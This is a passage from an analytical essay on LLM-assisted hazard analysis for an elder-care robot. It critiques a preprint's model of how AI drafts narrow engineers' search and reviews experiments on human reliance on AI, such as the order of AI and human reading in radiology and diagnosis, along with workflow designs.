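The estimated number of unseen hazards fell from about 11 to one. Caseley and colleagues suggest that hazard identification had matured. That may be right, but the combined lists also became shorter, so the contractors may have moved towards the same standard set of hazards without finding more of the unusual ones. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that a careless second analyst who finds only the easy hazards can make the first analyst's list look complete.

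The estimate also depends on which entries are counted as the same hazard. One contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed stressful working conditions, poor training and poor manuals separately. An LLM's wording would make matching similarly difficult. In the example with 40 and 30 hazards, an auditor who recognised only 16 of the 20 matches would estimate a total of 75 instead of 60.

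People can also mistake agreement for completeness without using a formula. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models workers who treat an AI's evidence as new even when it largely repeats their own. When the overlap is large, a stronger AI can make these workers less accurate because it gives them more evidence to count twice. This isn't inevitable, since AI help still raised accuracy by 21 percentage points in the study's data. But an engineer whose list closely matches the AI's could easily conclude that little is missing, even though both found only the ordinary hazards.

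### The cost of false alarms

The simple argument leaves out the invalid hazards that an AI also lists, which someone has to sort out. Radpour acknowledges this but calls a false positive "an operational friction", whereas a missed hazard can be a catastrophe. That is reasonable for a laboratory warning that a chemist can dismiss in a few seconds. But a hazard analysis may contain many false alarms, and each may take minutes to reject.

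Suppose the AI finds 70 of the robot's 100 hazards, but only 37% of the rows in its draft are valid, the highest share in the HAZOP study by Lee, Park and colleagues. The draft then has about 189 rows, of which 119 are false alarms. Checking every row takes nearly 16 hours at five minutes each. If the engineer's and the AI's misses are independent, the draft adds 14 hazards that the engineer missed, and each takes just over an hour of checking to find. In the example with ordinary and contextual hazards, the draft adds about four, and each takes nearly four hours. The engineer might find more hazards by spending those 16 hours in the user's home.

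False alarms take up more time if the engineer doesn't reject them early. The Ministry of Defence contractors spent 165 and 200 hours setting up their hazard logs, which ended up with 40 and 41 entries. That is four to five hours per entry, though some of the work didn't depend on the number of hazards.

The engineer may also reject real hazards along with the false ones. Strigini and colleagues distinguish between noticing a suspicious feature on a mammogram and judging it correctly, because the software helps only with noticing. If the engineer and the AI together notice 94% of the robot's hazards, as in Radpour's example, but the engineer wrongly dismisses 5% of those, the share missing from the final analysis rises from 6% to 10.7%. An engineer who has just rejected a hundred invalid rows may well dismiss more than 5%.

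Shi and colleagues found that it was hard to pick out an AI's useful contributions. If someone could always tell whether the people or Sonnet had the right answer, accuracy would have been 78%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The researchers tested rules for choosing between human and AI answers in 260 set-ups. Even with the best rule for each set-up, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the better source alone.

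An invalid hazard that stays in the analysis can also make the system less safe. Suppose the AI claims that the robot's arm could overheat during a normal lift, and the engineers add an automatic shutdown to prevent it. If the arm can't get that hot, the shutdown protects nobody, but a faulty temperature sensor could now stop the robot while it is lifting the user out of bed.

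## A mathematical model of the narrowing effect and what its numbers support

Radpour assumes that an engineer finds the same hazards whether or not she has read the AI's list. Siddique's March 2026 preprint drops that assumption. Its model reduces the engineer's chance of finding a hazard that the AI missed, using one factor for each way the AI's draft might hinder her. In the main example, an engineer who would find 85% of the hazards alone ends up with 68% when she starts from an AI draft.

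Siddique chose these factors to illustrate the model and says they are not measurements from safety engineering. The preprint has a single author, and some of its printed results don't follow from its formulas.

### Four workflows and four formulas

In the AI-first workflow, the AI drafts the analysis of the elder-care robot, and the engineer reads all of it before adding hazards of her own. In the independent workflow, the engineers and the AI analyse the robot without seeing each other's lists, and a lead analyst then merges the lists and settles any conflicts. In the human-first workflow, the engineer completes an analysis, the AI looks for gaps in it, and she decides which suggestions to accept. In the support-only workflow, engineers do all the safety reasoning, while the AI formats tables, fills in templates and cross-references standards.

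Each formula gives Q, the expected share of the robot's hazards in the final analysis. The chance that one engineer working alone finds a given hazard is *q_h*, and the chance that the AI finds it is *q_AI*. Siddique sets these to 0.85 and 0.65 throughout. The formula for the AI-first workflow is:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − αβηγ q_h)^k]

Here *k* is the number of reviewers. With one reviewer, the formula simplifies to:

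Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × αβηγ × q_h

The first term covers the hazards in the draft, all of which the reviewer is assumed to keep. The second covers the hazards missing from the draft. The four Greek letters are the narrowing factors, and a value of 1 means no loss.

| Factor | Meaning | Siddique's value |
|---|---|---|
| α, scope framing | Share of possible failures she can still think of after reading the draft's categories | 0.8 |
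| β, attention allocation | Share of her effort left for open search after checking the rows | 0.3 |
| η, confidence asymmetry | Share of her own findings she keeps although the AI didn't list them | 0.7 |
| γ, time compression | Time she gets, as a share of what an analysis without AI would get | 0.6 |

The formula for the independent workflow is:

Q = 1 − ρ q_shared − (1 − ρ)(1 − q_h)^k (1 − q_AI)

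In the formula, ρ is the share of hazards on which people and the AI succeed or fail together, though Siddique calls it a correlation. They all miss such a hazard with probability *q_shared*, and they miss the other hazards independently. With three engineers, ρ = 0.3 and *q_shared* = 0.4, everyone misses the same 12% of hazards. Three engineers and an AI rarely all miss the same hazard by chance, so the last term is tiny and Q is 0.88.

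The human-first formula starts from what the engineer found and adds the AI's contribution:

Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × η_accept × (1 − ρ_rev) × q_AI

The share of the AI's valid suggestions that she accepts is *η_accept*, which Siddique sets to 0.7. The AI may also follow her way of dividing up the robot and so repeat her omissions. Siddique sets the strength of this effect, *ρ_rev*, to 0.3. If it were 1, the AI would add nothing. With these values the AI adds almost 5 percentage points, and Q is 0.90.

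In the support-only workflow, the AI adds no hazards, so Q can't exceed *q_h*:

Q = q_h × (1 − εδ)

The risk here is that the AI ends up doing some of the safety reasoning, for example by filling in a severity rating while completing a template. The chance of this is ε, and the share of hazards it affects is δ. With ε = 0.03 and δ = 0.5, Q is 0.84. Siddique also assumes that the AI saves 30% of the time spent on auxiliary work, but the formula doesn't include hazards that the engineers might find in that time.

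### How the AI-first result falls to 68%

Suppose the robot has 100 hazards. The AI lists 65 and misses 35. If the draft had no effect on the engineer, she would find 85% of those 35, or about 30, and the final analysis would contain 95. But her 30 falls to 24 because she adopts the draft's categories, to 7 because she spends most of her effort on checking, to 5 because she doubts her own findings, and to 3 because the schedule is shorter. The final analysis has 68 hazards, 17 fewer than the 85 she would have found alone.

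Most of the loss comes from the attention factor of 0.3, which is probably too low for two reasons. One is that it leaves out the time an unaided engineer spends on routine hazards. If she spends half her time on them, she has 50% left for open search, compared with the reviewer's 30%. The factor should then be 0.6, which raises the result from 0.68 to 0.71.

The other reason is that the model makes findings proportional to time. When managers cut an analysis from 40 hours to 24, for example, Siddique treats this as a 40% loss in the engineer's ability to find hazards. But engineers usually find the obvious hazards early, so the last hours tend to yield less than the first. Suppose each hour uncovers the same fraction of the remaining hazards. An engineer who finds 85% of the hazards in 40 hours would then find 68% in 24, a loss of 20%. Applying this curve to both the attention and the time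 factors gives an AI-first result of 0.71, and neither correction brings the result near 0.85.

Siddique also claims that the narrowing effects multiply to cause a loss far greater than "naive additive estimates". If this means adding up the separate losses, the claim is wrong, because multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a larger loss than adding the separate losses. In the example, losses of 20%, 70%, 30% and 40% add up to 160%, while multiplying the factors gives a loss of 90%. The product could still overstate the loss if the mechanisms overlap. For example, an engineer who has no time to search beyond the draft's headings loses little more by also failing to think beyond them.

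### When the draft stops doing harm

The formula can also show how good the AI must be for an AI-first analysis to match the engineer working alone. For one reviewer, setting Q to at least *q_h* and solving for *q_AI* gives Siddique's condition:

q_AI ≥ q_h (1 − αβηγ) / (1 − αβηγ q_h)

Siddique puts this threshold at 0.74 in the example, but the same formula and values give 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914, or about 0.84. The difference would matter to a company that used the condition as a decision rule, as Siddique recommends. An AI that finds 78% of hazards would pass the 0.74 threshold, yet the formula predicts that the final analysis would include 80% of them, 5 percentage points fewer than the engineer would find alone.

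Siddique also suggests using the condition to set a minimum time for an analysis, but with the example's other values, no amount of time is enough. Even an engineer with the full 40 hours reaches only 0.70. Reaching 0.85 would require a time factor of about 4, and the maximum in the model is 1.

Milder factors reverse the result. With 0.95 for scope framing, 0.8 for attention, 0.95 for confidence and no time cut, the recalculated AI-first result is about 0.865, slightly better than the engineer alone. With Siddique's values for the engineer and the AI, the four factors must multiply to at least 0.67 for the draft to do no harm, but in Siddique's example they multiply to 0.10.

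Siddique's claim that the qualitative conclusions hold across a wide range of values is partly fair. Four losses of 10% each would bring the result to 0.845, just below that of the engineer alone, and a company would find losses that small hard to notice. But no one has shown that real losses in hazard analysis are that large, so we can't tell from the model whether an AI draft helps or harms.

The outcome also depends on how many hazards the engineer would find alone. In the formula, an AI-first analysis never contains fewer hazards than the AI found. If an engineer alone would find 50% and the AI finds 65%, the draft helps no matter how much it narrows her search. The rough estimate that each antibiotic team found about a third of the failure modes would put many analyses in this position. But if the AI finds only 30%, as the LLMs did on construction photographs without guidance, Siddique's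 factors give a final result of 36%.

The result can't fall below the AI's own share if reviewers keep every valid hazard in the draft, but people don't always do that. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, clinicians read mammograms after either an AI or another person had read them, and they dismissed a small number of cancers that the AI had correctly identified. If the robot's engineer wrongly rejected 5% of the AI's valid hazards, Siddique's 0.68 would fall to about 0.65.

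But the same study found that when the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI rather than a person. A colleague's draft might therefore narrow a reviewer's search more than an AI's, a possibility Siddique's model leaves out. Overall, final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first, at 80.8% compared with 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

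When the engineer and the AI tend to miss the same hazards, it is harder for her to do as well with an AI draft as she would alone. In the earlier example with ordinary and contextual hazards, the engineer finds 80 of 100 alone and the AI finds 70. Starting from the AI's list, she needs to find 10 of the 30 it missed to match her unaided result. If their misses were independent, she would find 24 of those 30 unaided, so she could lose more than half of the 24 to narrowing and still match it. With the overlap, she would find only about 14 unaided and could lose only about 30% of them.

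### Comparing the workflows on equal terms

Siddique's comparison of the four workflows gives 68% for AI-first, 88% for independent, 84% for support-only and 90% for human-first. But the independent figure assumes three engineers, while the others assume one. With the same formula and the same shared blind spots, three engineers score 87.8% without the AI and 87.9% with it, so nearly all the gain over a single engineer comes from the two extra people.

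With one engineer, the independent formula gives 0.843 for the merged list. This is impossible, because the merged list includes everything on the engineer's list, which alone covers 0.85 of the hazards. The formula also gives 0.775 for one engineer with no AI, when it should return the input value of 0.85. The error comes from adding the shared blind spots to the 15% that the engineer misses, when they should be counted as part of it.

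To correct this, suppose again that the robot has 100 hazards and everyone misses the same 12. The engineer misses 15 in total, including 3 others, and the AI misses 35, including 23 others. These other misses fall among the 70 hazards on which the engineer and the AI succeed or fail independently, so both miss about one of the 70 (3 × 23 / 70). The merged list lacks 13 hazards, and Q is 0.87.

The formulas for the human-first and independent workflows also omit time pressure. Siddique says that it applies to the engineer's first pass in the human-first workflow and, at a factor of about 0.85, to the independent workflow. The following table shows all four workflows recalculated with one engineer and the same time factor within each column, using the corrected count for the independent workflow.

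| Workflow | Siddique's result | Full time | Time factor 0.85 | Time factor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| AI-first | 0.68 (time factor 0.6) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Independent | 0.88 (three engineers) | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Support-only | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Human-first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The human-first workflow drops from 0.90 to 0.81 with a modest time cut, below an engineer with the full time and no AI. With the cut that Siddique applies to the AI-first workflow, it does no better than AI-first. Its advantage in the preprint therefore depends partly on managers not cutting the engineer's time. They may well be less inclined to cut it when she visibly writes the whole analysis herself, but Siddique has no data on this.

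The last column also shows why the baseline matters. An AI-first analysis that finds 68% of the hazards is much worse than what an engineer would produce in 40 hours, but much better than the 51% she would find alone in 24. A company that will shorten the schedule regardless should compare the AI-first analysis with the 51%.

The table doesn't establish a ranking, since it keeps Siddique's other assumptions. The independent formula includes blind spots that everyone shares, but the AI-first and human-first formulas don't. The AI-first formula would therefore give 0.95 for one reviewer with no narrowing, while the independent formula can't exceed 0.88 with any number of engineers. Part of the difference between the workflows would disappear if Siddique treated blind spots the same way in all four.

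The paper also contains smaller errors. Siddique reports that the support-only result falls to 0.80 if ε rises to 0.15, but the formula gives 0.79. In the comparison, Siddique counts one narrowing mechanism as active in the human-first workflow, although its definition lists two, doubt and time pressure.

### What experiments suggest about the size of the loss

Medical experiments offer a rough check on the first three factors combined. Researchers can divide the share of items omitted by the software that people find when using it by the share they find without it. A ratio of 1 means the software's omissions did no harm. Siddique's example implies a ratio of 0.17 before the time cut.

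In the mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, readers with the software recalled 21% of the cancers it had left unmarked, compared with 46% among readers without it, a ratio of 0.46. For cancers where the software had marked only the wrong places, the figures were 53% and 66%, a ratio of 0.80. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Excluding them raises the ratio to 0.61 for unmarked cancers and 0.82 for wrongly marked ones.

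That experiment compared different groups of readers, whereas Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had the same radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, first without AI and then with three supposed AI systems. The sessions were at least a month apart. The researchers made up the AI's results so that they could choose its errors, and they had it label four lung cancers "Normal". Without AI, the five radiologists in the analysis failed to recommend a follow-up scan for these four cancers 2.7% of the time. When the AI labelled the cancers "Normal", that rose to between 20.7% and 33.0%. The radiologists still detected 69 to 82% as many of these cancers as they had without AI.

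The best of the three AI results came when the supposed AI also drew a box around the suspicious area on each X-ray it labelled abnormal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved the radiologists effort, which left them more attention for the X-rays the AI had called normal. That would support Siddique's idea that checking AI output competes with open search. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may also have helped.

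The next table applies Siddique's AI-first formula to these ratios, assuming one reviewer and no reduction in time. The code-review ratio is a rough estimate from the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, calculated by dividing one in seven (with ChatGPT's review) by one half (without it).

| Source of the ratio | Ratio | AI-first result (engineer alone: 0.85) |
|---|---|---|
| Siddique's illustrative factors | 0.17 | 0.70 |
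| Code review, Tufano and colleagues | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Unmarked cancers, Alberdi and colleagues | 0.46 to 0.61 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Wrongly marked cancers, Alberdi and colleagues | 0.80 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Cancers labelled normal, Bernstein and colleagues | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.85 to 0.89 |

The experimental estimates are all milder than Siddique's example, and they fall on both sides of the break-even ratio of 0.67. They support the view that people find less of what an AI omits, but they don't show whether the final hazard analysis would be better or worse. They are also uncertain. Bernstein and colleagues had only five radiologists and four such cancers, and none of these experiments tested hazard analysis.

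### Whether the effect depends "entirely" on the workflow

In the model, whether AI assistance improves or degrades an analysis depends partly on the AI's capability, and Siddique's own threshold for doing no harm is a level of that capability. If the AI finds 90% of the hazards instead of 65%, and every narrowing factor stays the same, the AI-first result rises from 0.68 to 0.91 and the draft now helps. This contradicts Siddique's conclusion that the same tool improves or degrades an analysis "depending entirely on how it is used".

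Siddique supports the claim with a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. As Siddique describes it, the same AI improved people's performance on some tasks and worsened it on others. This is better evidence that the AI's ability at a particular task matters than that the workflow decides everything.

Good AI output can improve people's judgments overall even if they often follow its mistakes. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, clinicians followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it had missed an abnormality, but such misses made up only about 3% of all cases. With the AI's help, the clinicians' AUC rose from 68.9% to 90.0%. AUC measures how well they told abnormal findings from normal ones, and guessing would give 50%. The study doesn't report how many of the AI's misses the same clinicians would have caught alone, so we can't tell from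 the 70% how much harm the misses did.

The workflow still matters in the model. With the AI fixed at 65% and no time cut, the engineer gets 0.70 if she reads its list first and 0.90 if she completes her own analysis first. Siddique also advises choosing a workflow for each activity in a project, which is reasonable because AI performance varies so much. A company might let an LLM draft the list of ways the robot's battery can fail, but have engineers work out on their own how a confused user might behave.

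The most useful part of the model doesn't need the four factors or any assumption about independence. Among the hazards that the AI lists, the engineer will probably include more than she would have found alone. Among the hazards it omits, she will probably include fewer. The effect of the draft on the final analysis is:

change = (listed hazards gained) − (omitted hazards lost)

In the earlier example with 80 hazards, the engineer gained 22 of the hazards in the draft and lost 6 of the others, so the analysis improved by 16 hazards. A better AI increases the possible gain and leaves fewer hazards to lose. A workflow that protects the engineer's own search reduces the loss. Researchers should also weight the hazards by severity, because the 6 lost may matter more than the 22 gained.

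Alberdi and colleagues designed their mammography experiment to estimate, for each type of case, the probability that a person fails when the software has failed, for use in models like those of Strigini and colleagues. Researchers can measure this probability directly, but to measure Siddique's separate factors they would need to know why the person failed.

### An experiment to measure the factors

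Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyse hazards using each workflow while researchers record how the engineers spend their effort, which findings they keep and what they discover independently. For the AI-first workflow, such a study could use a draft with known hazards removed.

The researchers would choose two systems, such as the elder-care robot and an infusion pump. Several expert teams would analyse each one without AI, and the researchers would pool the teams' lists and add hazards from incident reports. For each system, they would then write a draft that leaves out 20 of these hazards. They should leave out hazards that real LLM drafts tend to omit, because hazards deleted at random might be easier for people to think of. The pooled list doesn't have to be complete, since the researchers only need to count how many of the 20 each engineer finds.

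Each engineer would analyse one system with the draft and the other from a blank table, with the order and the system that gets the draft chosen at random. This keeps the advantage of comparing people with themselves, as Bernstein and colleagues did, without asking anyone to analyse the same system twice. The two sets of omitted hazards should be about equally difficult, and experts may be able to judge that in advance. In the mammography research, six experienced readers estimated how many of their colleagues would recall each cancer, and their estimates correlated at 0.84 with the actual numbers.

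The main result would be the share of the 20 hazards that engineers find with the draft, divided by the share they find without it. Further measurements could separate the factors:

- **Scope framing.** Some engineers would get only the draft's headings, with no rows to check. If they find fewer of the 20 hazards than engineers with a blank table, the categories alone narrow the search.
- **Attention.** Time logs, and extra hours for some reviewers, would show how many hazards the lost search time costs.
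- **Confidence.** The factor is the share of valid hazards in engineers' private notes that reaches the final analysis with the draft, divided by the same share without it.
- **Time compression.** Some engineers without a draft would get 24 hours and others 40. The factor is the ratio of hazards found, which may be well above the ratio of hours.

If Siddique's model is right, the product of the first three factors should roughly equal the main result when reviewers with and without the draft have the same total time. A much smaller product would mean the mechanisms overlap and the model counts some losses twice.

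The study would need more people than most experiments in this field have had. Suppose engineers find 10 of the 20 omitted hazards on average without the draft and 7 with it, and individual results have a standard deviation of 3.5. The researchers would then need about 22 engineers in each of two separate groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having each engineer work under both conditions should reduce that number, but testing each factor separately would raise it.

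The researchers shouldn't rely on engineers to report whether the draft narrowed their search. Ten of the readers who had used the mammography software returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, although it had missed about twice as many. Five found its marks more useful than before, partly because fewer of them seemed distracting.

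To compare all four workflows, the researchers would add groups for the other three, with the same number of engineers and the same total hours in each. They would also need to repeat the test after the engineers had used AI drafts for some months, because Siddique expects the narrowing factors to change with experience.

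## Whether the human or the AI should go first

In Siddique's calculations, an engineer who completes her own analysis before seeing the AI's list finds more hazards than one who starts from the list. This supports the common advice to think before consulting the AI. No experiment seems to have tested that advice on hazard analysis. Medical researchers have tested both orders with the same AI and found that the order made little difference to overall accuracy.

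### Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's findings

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each radiologist examined X-rays of 40 dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and flags from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could change it after seeing the AI's results.

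The radiologists who saw the AI's flags from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% in the group that answered first. Seeing the flags early made people more likely to accept both the correct ones and the wrong ones, so accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds per image.

For hazard analysis, the findings that the AI failed to flag matter more. When the AI missed a type of finding on which radiologists usually agree, those who had seen the AI's results from the start also missed it 27% of the time, compared with 25% for those who had answered first. The order therefore had almost no effect on how often they missed these findings. But the AI missed only about 16 findings in the whole set, and the screen listed all 33 possible findings for every image, a reminder that engineers reviewing an FMEA don't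 have.

One result fits Siddique's idea that people doubt a finding the AI doesn't share. When radiologists marked something the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its results from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, versus 6% for the other group. The difference is uncertain because the study had so few participants, and asking a colleague is much better than crossing out the finding.

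One drawback of answering first was that the radiologists then made little use of the AI, changing only 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions. By the study's figures, the AI flagged roughly 450 findings that they hadn't marked, and they adopted 47, about one in ten. They were right to reject some of the others, because many of the flags were wrong. Still, Siddique's human-first calculation assumes that an engineer accepts 70% of the AI's valid suggestions. If the engineer accepted only 10%, the AI would add less than 1 percentage point to the analysis instead of almost 5.

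### Doctors who got the AI's opinion first or second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested both orders with a version of GPT-4 that had custom instructions. In December 2024 and January 2025, 70 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, a doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis, and proposed up to three next steps. In one group, 27 doctors could read the LLM's analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, gave the LLM the case and their answers, and then kept or revised them. Two physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them.

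| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% | – |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The score without AI comes from the first answers of the doctors who saw the LLM's analysis second. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.7 to 7.6 points. The researchers recruited enough doctors to detect a 10-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference.

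This result counts against the strong form of the narrowing claim, which is that people do worse whenever they read the AI's output first. Another difference between the groups should have favoured the doctors who answered first. They automatically received the LLM's comparison of its analysis with theirs, including a critique of each diagnosis, while the others got it only if they wanted it.

The result is compatible with a weaker claim, that reading the AI's output first does harm when the AI misses a lot. If we treat the scores as shares of hazards found and put 75% for the human, 87% for the AI and no time cut into Siddique's formulas, we get 89% for AI-first and 86% for human-first. AI-first scores higher because an AI this good leaves little for its reader to overlook. LLMs that found about 30% of the hazards in construction photographs would leave far more. The doctors also needed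 only three diagnoses per case, whereas an engineer never knows how many hazards there are to find. And the average score could have risen even if the doctors did worse on the points the LLM got wrong.

The better order may also depend on how much time people have. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, a 2026 experiment, varied both the time available and when participants could use an LLM, in a task that included an essay. Access from the start helped participants who were short of time. With enough time, participants did best when they worked alone before getting access, and earlier access showed a trend towards worse essays. Even then, late access mainly preserved the performance that people had without an LLM. Writing an essay differs from analysing hazards, but the results suggest that a company shouldn't combine human-first work with a tight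 deadline.

### Interfaces that make people commit to an answer

Software can make the human go first by hiding the AI's output until the user has entered an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong.

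In one version, participants had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. A second version showed the suggestion only if they clicked a button, and a third made them wait 30 seconds for it. Together, these three designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. People still accepted some wrong suggestions where they would have chosen better alone.

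Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most, finding them harder to use and liking and trusting them less. A safety manager who asks engineers which interface they prefer may therefore choose the one that protects them least. The protective designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most.

Other experiments with laypeople have had weaker results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which answering first improved predictions only slightly, and an earlier one of their own in which the order made no detectable difference.

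Committing to an answer could also make a mistake harder to correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their evidence and their confidence before seeing the LLM's answer. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the LLM or reinforce a wrong first estimate. An engineer who has decided that the robot's main danger is the arm hitting someone may likewise read an AI's row about missed medicine as a minor software fault.

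### Who leads the work after the first idea

Writing something down first offers little protection if the AI then takes over. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to invent new uses for car features such as cameras and speakers. Some worked without an LLM, and some chatted freely with GPT-4.1. The rest wrote down their own idea first. GPT-4.1 then either rewrote it, suggested changes, or helped the person develop it with facts, analogies and questions.

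Four innovation staff from a car manufacturer rated the ideas for originality and usefulness. To measure variety, the researchers converted each idea into numbers that represent its meaning and calculated how far it was from the average of the other ideas in its group.

| | Quality | Variety | Mental effort (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 2.68 | 0.343 | 57 |
| Free chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 50 |
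| LLM rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 41 |
| LLM suggests changes | 2.78 | 0.333 | 58 |
| LLM asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 60 |

The rewritten ideas were the best on average but also the most alike, even though everyone in that group had started with their own idea. In 20 conversations the researchers examined from this group, 90% of participants accepted the LLM's rewrite. The starting ideas were limited to ten words, so the LLM could determine much of the final idea. People who answered the LLM's questions produced more varied ideas than the rewrite group and better ideas than people without an LLM, but they reported much more mental effort than the rewrite group.

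Maier and colleagues repeated the comparison with 640 people who invented products for students. Ideas that the LLM rewrote in one go were again less varied than those developed through questions. But when the LLM rewrote ideas in stages and let people choose between options, variety was not significantly lower than with questions. The loss of variety seems to depend partly on whether people make choices during the rewriting.

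In a hazard analysis, an engineer might write the row "user wakes at night, doesn't know what the robot is, fights the arm". An LLM asked to tidy the row could turn it into "unexpected contact between user and manipulator; add collision detection". The new row looks more professional, but it leaves out the darkness and the user's fear, and collision detection wouldn't stop the user from falling while struggling. If the LLM instead asked who is in the room at night and what they understand about the robot, the engineer would have to supply the answer, and might think of other hazards in the process.

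### Two processes designed for hazard analysis

The research institute Fraunhofer IKS has built an assistant for HARA called AS-PHALT, which it describes as engineer-led. The process has three phases:

1. The engineer writes a short description of the system and where it will be used. The tool derives a list of requirements that state what the system should do, and the engineer corrects it.
2. The LLM proposes hazards based on the corrected description and on categories drawn from safety standards. The engineer removes duplicates, flags irrelevant entries and refines the list.
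3. The tool makes a first assessment of severity, exposure, probability and how easily people could avoid the harm. It uses these values to calculate a safety integrity level, a rating similar to the ASIL.

The engineer leads the description of the system, but the LLM proposes hazards first. For the elder-care robot, the first phase is a good time for the engineer to add that the robot stays in the bedroom overnight, and the LLM may then propose hazards in the dark. If she doesn't think about nighttime until she is reviewing hazards, she will already have read the LLM's list.

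Fraunhofer IKS evaluated this approach on one limited case of people and machines working together in manufacturing, using an LLM that could look up safety documents. The process produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary LLM and took less expert effort than the usual workshops, but the list was less complete than one made by experts alone. The reported results don't show whether engineers would have found more hazards by listing their own before seeing the LLM's.

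Constitutional Meta-STPA, an STPA system by Tetteh and colleagues, is designed to make the LLM encourage doubt about its own analysis. The LLM first lists losses and hazards and draws the control structure. The software then makes it consider every command, as described earlier, and write a safety rule for each unsafe control action. Eight automatic checks then look for problems such as vague wording, overconfidence and a missing statement of limitations. If they find errors, the software won't create a PDF or email the report unless an engineer overrides the block and gives a written reason, which the software records.

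Throughout, the LLM works under 21 principles, such as "Incompleteness Disclaimer", "Review Prompting" and "Challenge Encouragement". They are meant to make its output include a warning that hazards may be missing and a prompt for the engineer to look for them. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the principles raised the LLM's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had no such effect.

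These tests scored the LLM's output, so they don't show whether an engineer who reads the invitation finds anything more. A disclaimer that appears on every report is easy to skip. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine each AI explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence, and they may treat disclaimers the same way. The slots the LLM marked as not applicable could be more useful, because each comes with a reason that the engineer can challenge, such as a claim that it is never dangerous for the robot to release its arm late.

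### What human-first work costs

Human-first work saves less time because the engineer still has to write the whole analysis. In the earlier FMEA example, an AI draft halved the time for the routine rows. If the engineer writes them all first, she loses that saving and also has to review the AI's suggestions. The medical experiments found little or no delay from answering first, but their tasks took minutes, and a radiologist has to examine the X-ray whether or not an AI has seen it.

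The AI may also copy the engineer's view of the system. Everett and colleagues instructed their LLM to analyse each case independently, but found signs that the doctors' answers influenced it. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the LLM's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had answered first, compared with 3% when the LLM had gone first. The 3% is surprisingly low, since those doctors could read the LLM's list before writing their own. For the recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

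A safety team can avoid most of this problem by giving the LLM the design documents but not the engineer's list of hazards. The LLM can write its list while the engineer writes hers, and she can open it when she has finished. She still goes first, but her omissions can't influence the LLM's list, although both lists may miss some of the same hazards for other reasons.

It is also easy to skip the first step or do it carelessly. Six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first departed from the instructions in at least one case, while nobody in the other group did. Some of the six gave the LLM only the case and left out their own answers, so they may still have thought the case through first. But this was a one-hour session with a researcher on hand to help, and an engineer working alone towards a deadline has more reason to skip or rush the step. Even if software hides the draft until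 she has entered some hazards, she can type a few rows without much thought to unlock it.

### Splitting the robot's analysis

A team could have the human go first on some parts of the robot's safety analysis and the AI go first on others, depending on what LLMs tend to miss and how easily an engineer can check their output.

| Part of the analysis | Who starts | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How the woman and her daughter behave around the robot | Engineers | The hazards depend on facts about her and her home |
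| Control structure for STPA | Engineers and AI separately | Anything missing here is also missing from the later steps |
| Failures of the battery, motors and gripper | AI | Many are well documented, and engineers can check them quickly |
| Severity, exposure and controllability | Engineers | LLMs did badly at these ratings in the car benchmark |
| Formatting and cross-references | AI | This should involve no safety reasoning |

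The engineers should think through the woman's behaviour before they read the AI draft, because they can't forget the draft once they have read it. This needn't take extra time. The reviewer in the earlier example had three hours left for open search after checking the draft, and she could do that search first. She might go through the woman's day and night in order and write down what could go wrong at each point. For example, the woman might wake at three in the morning and not recognise the machine beside her bed.

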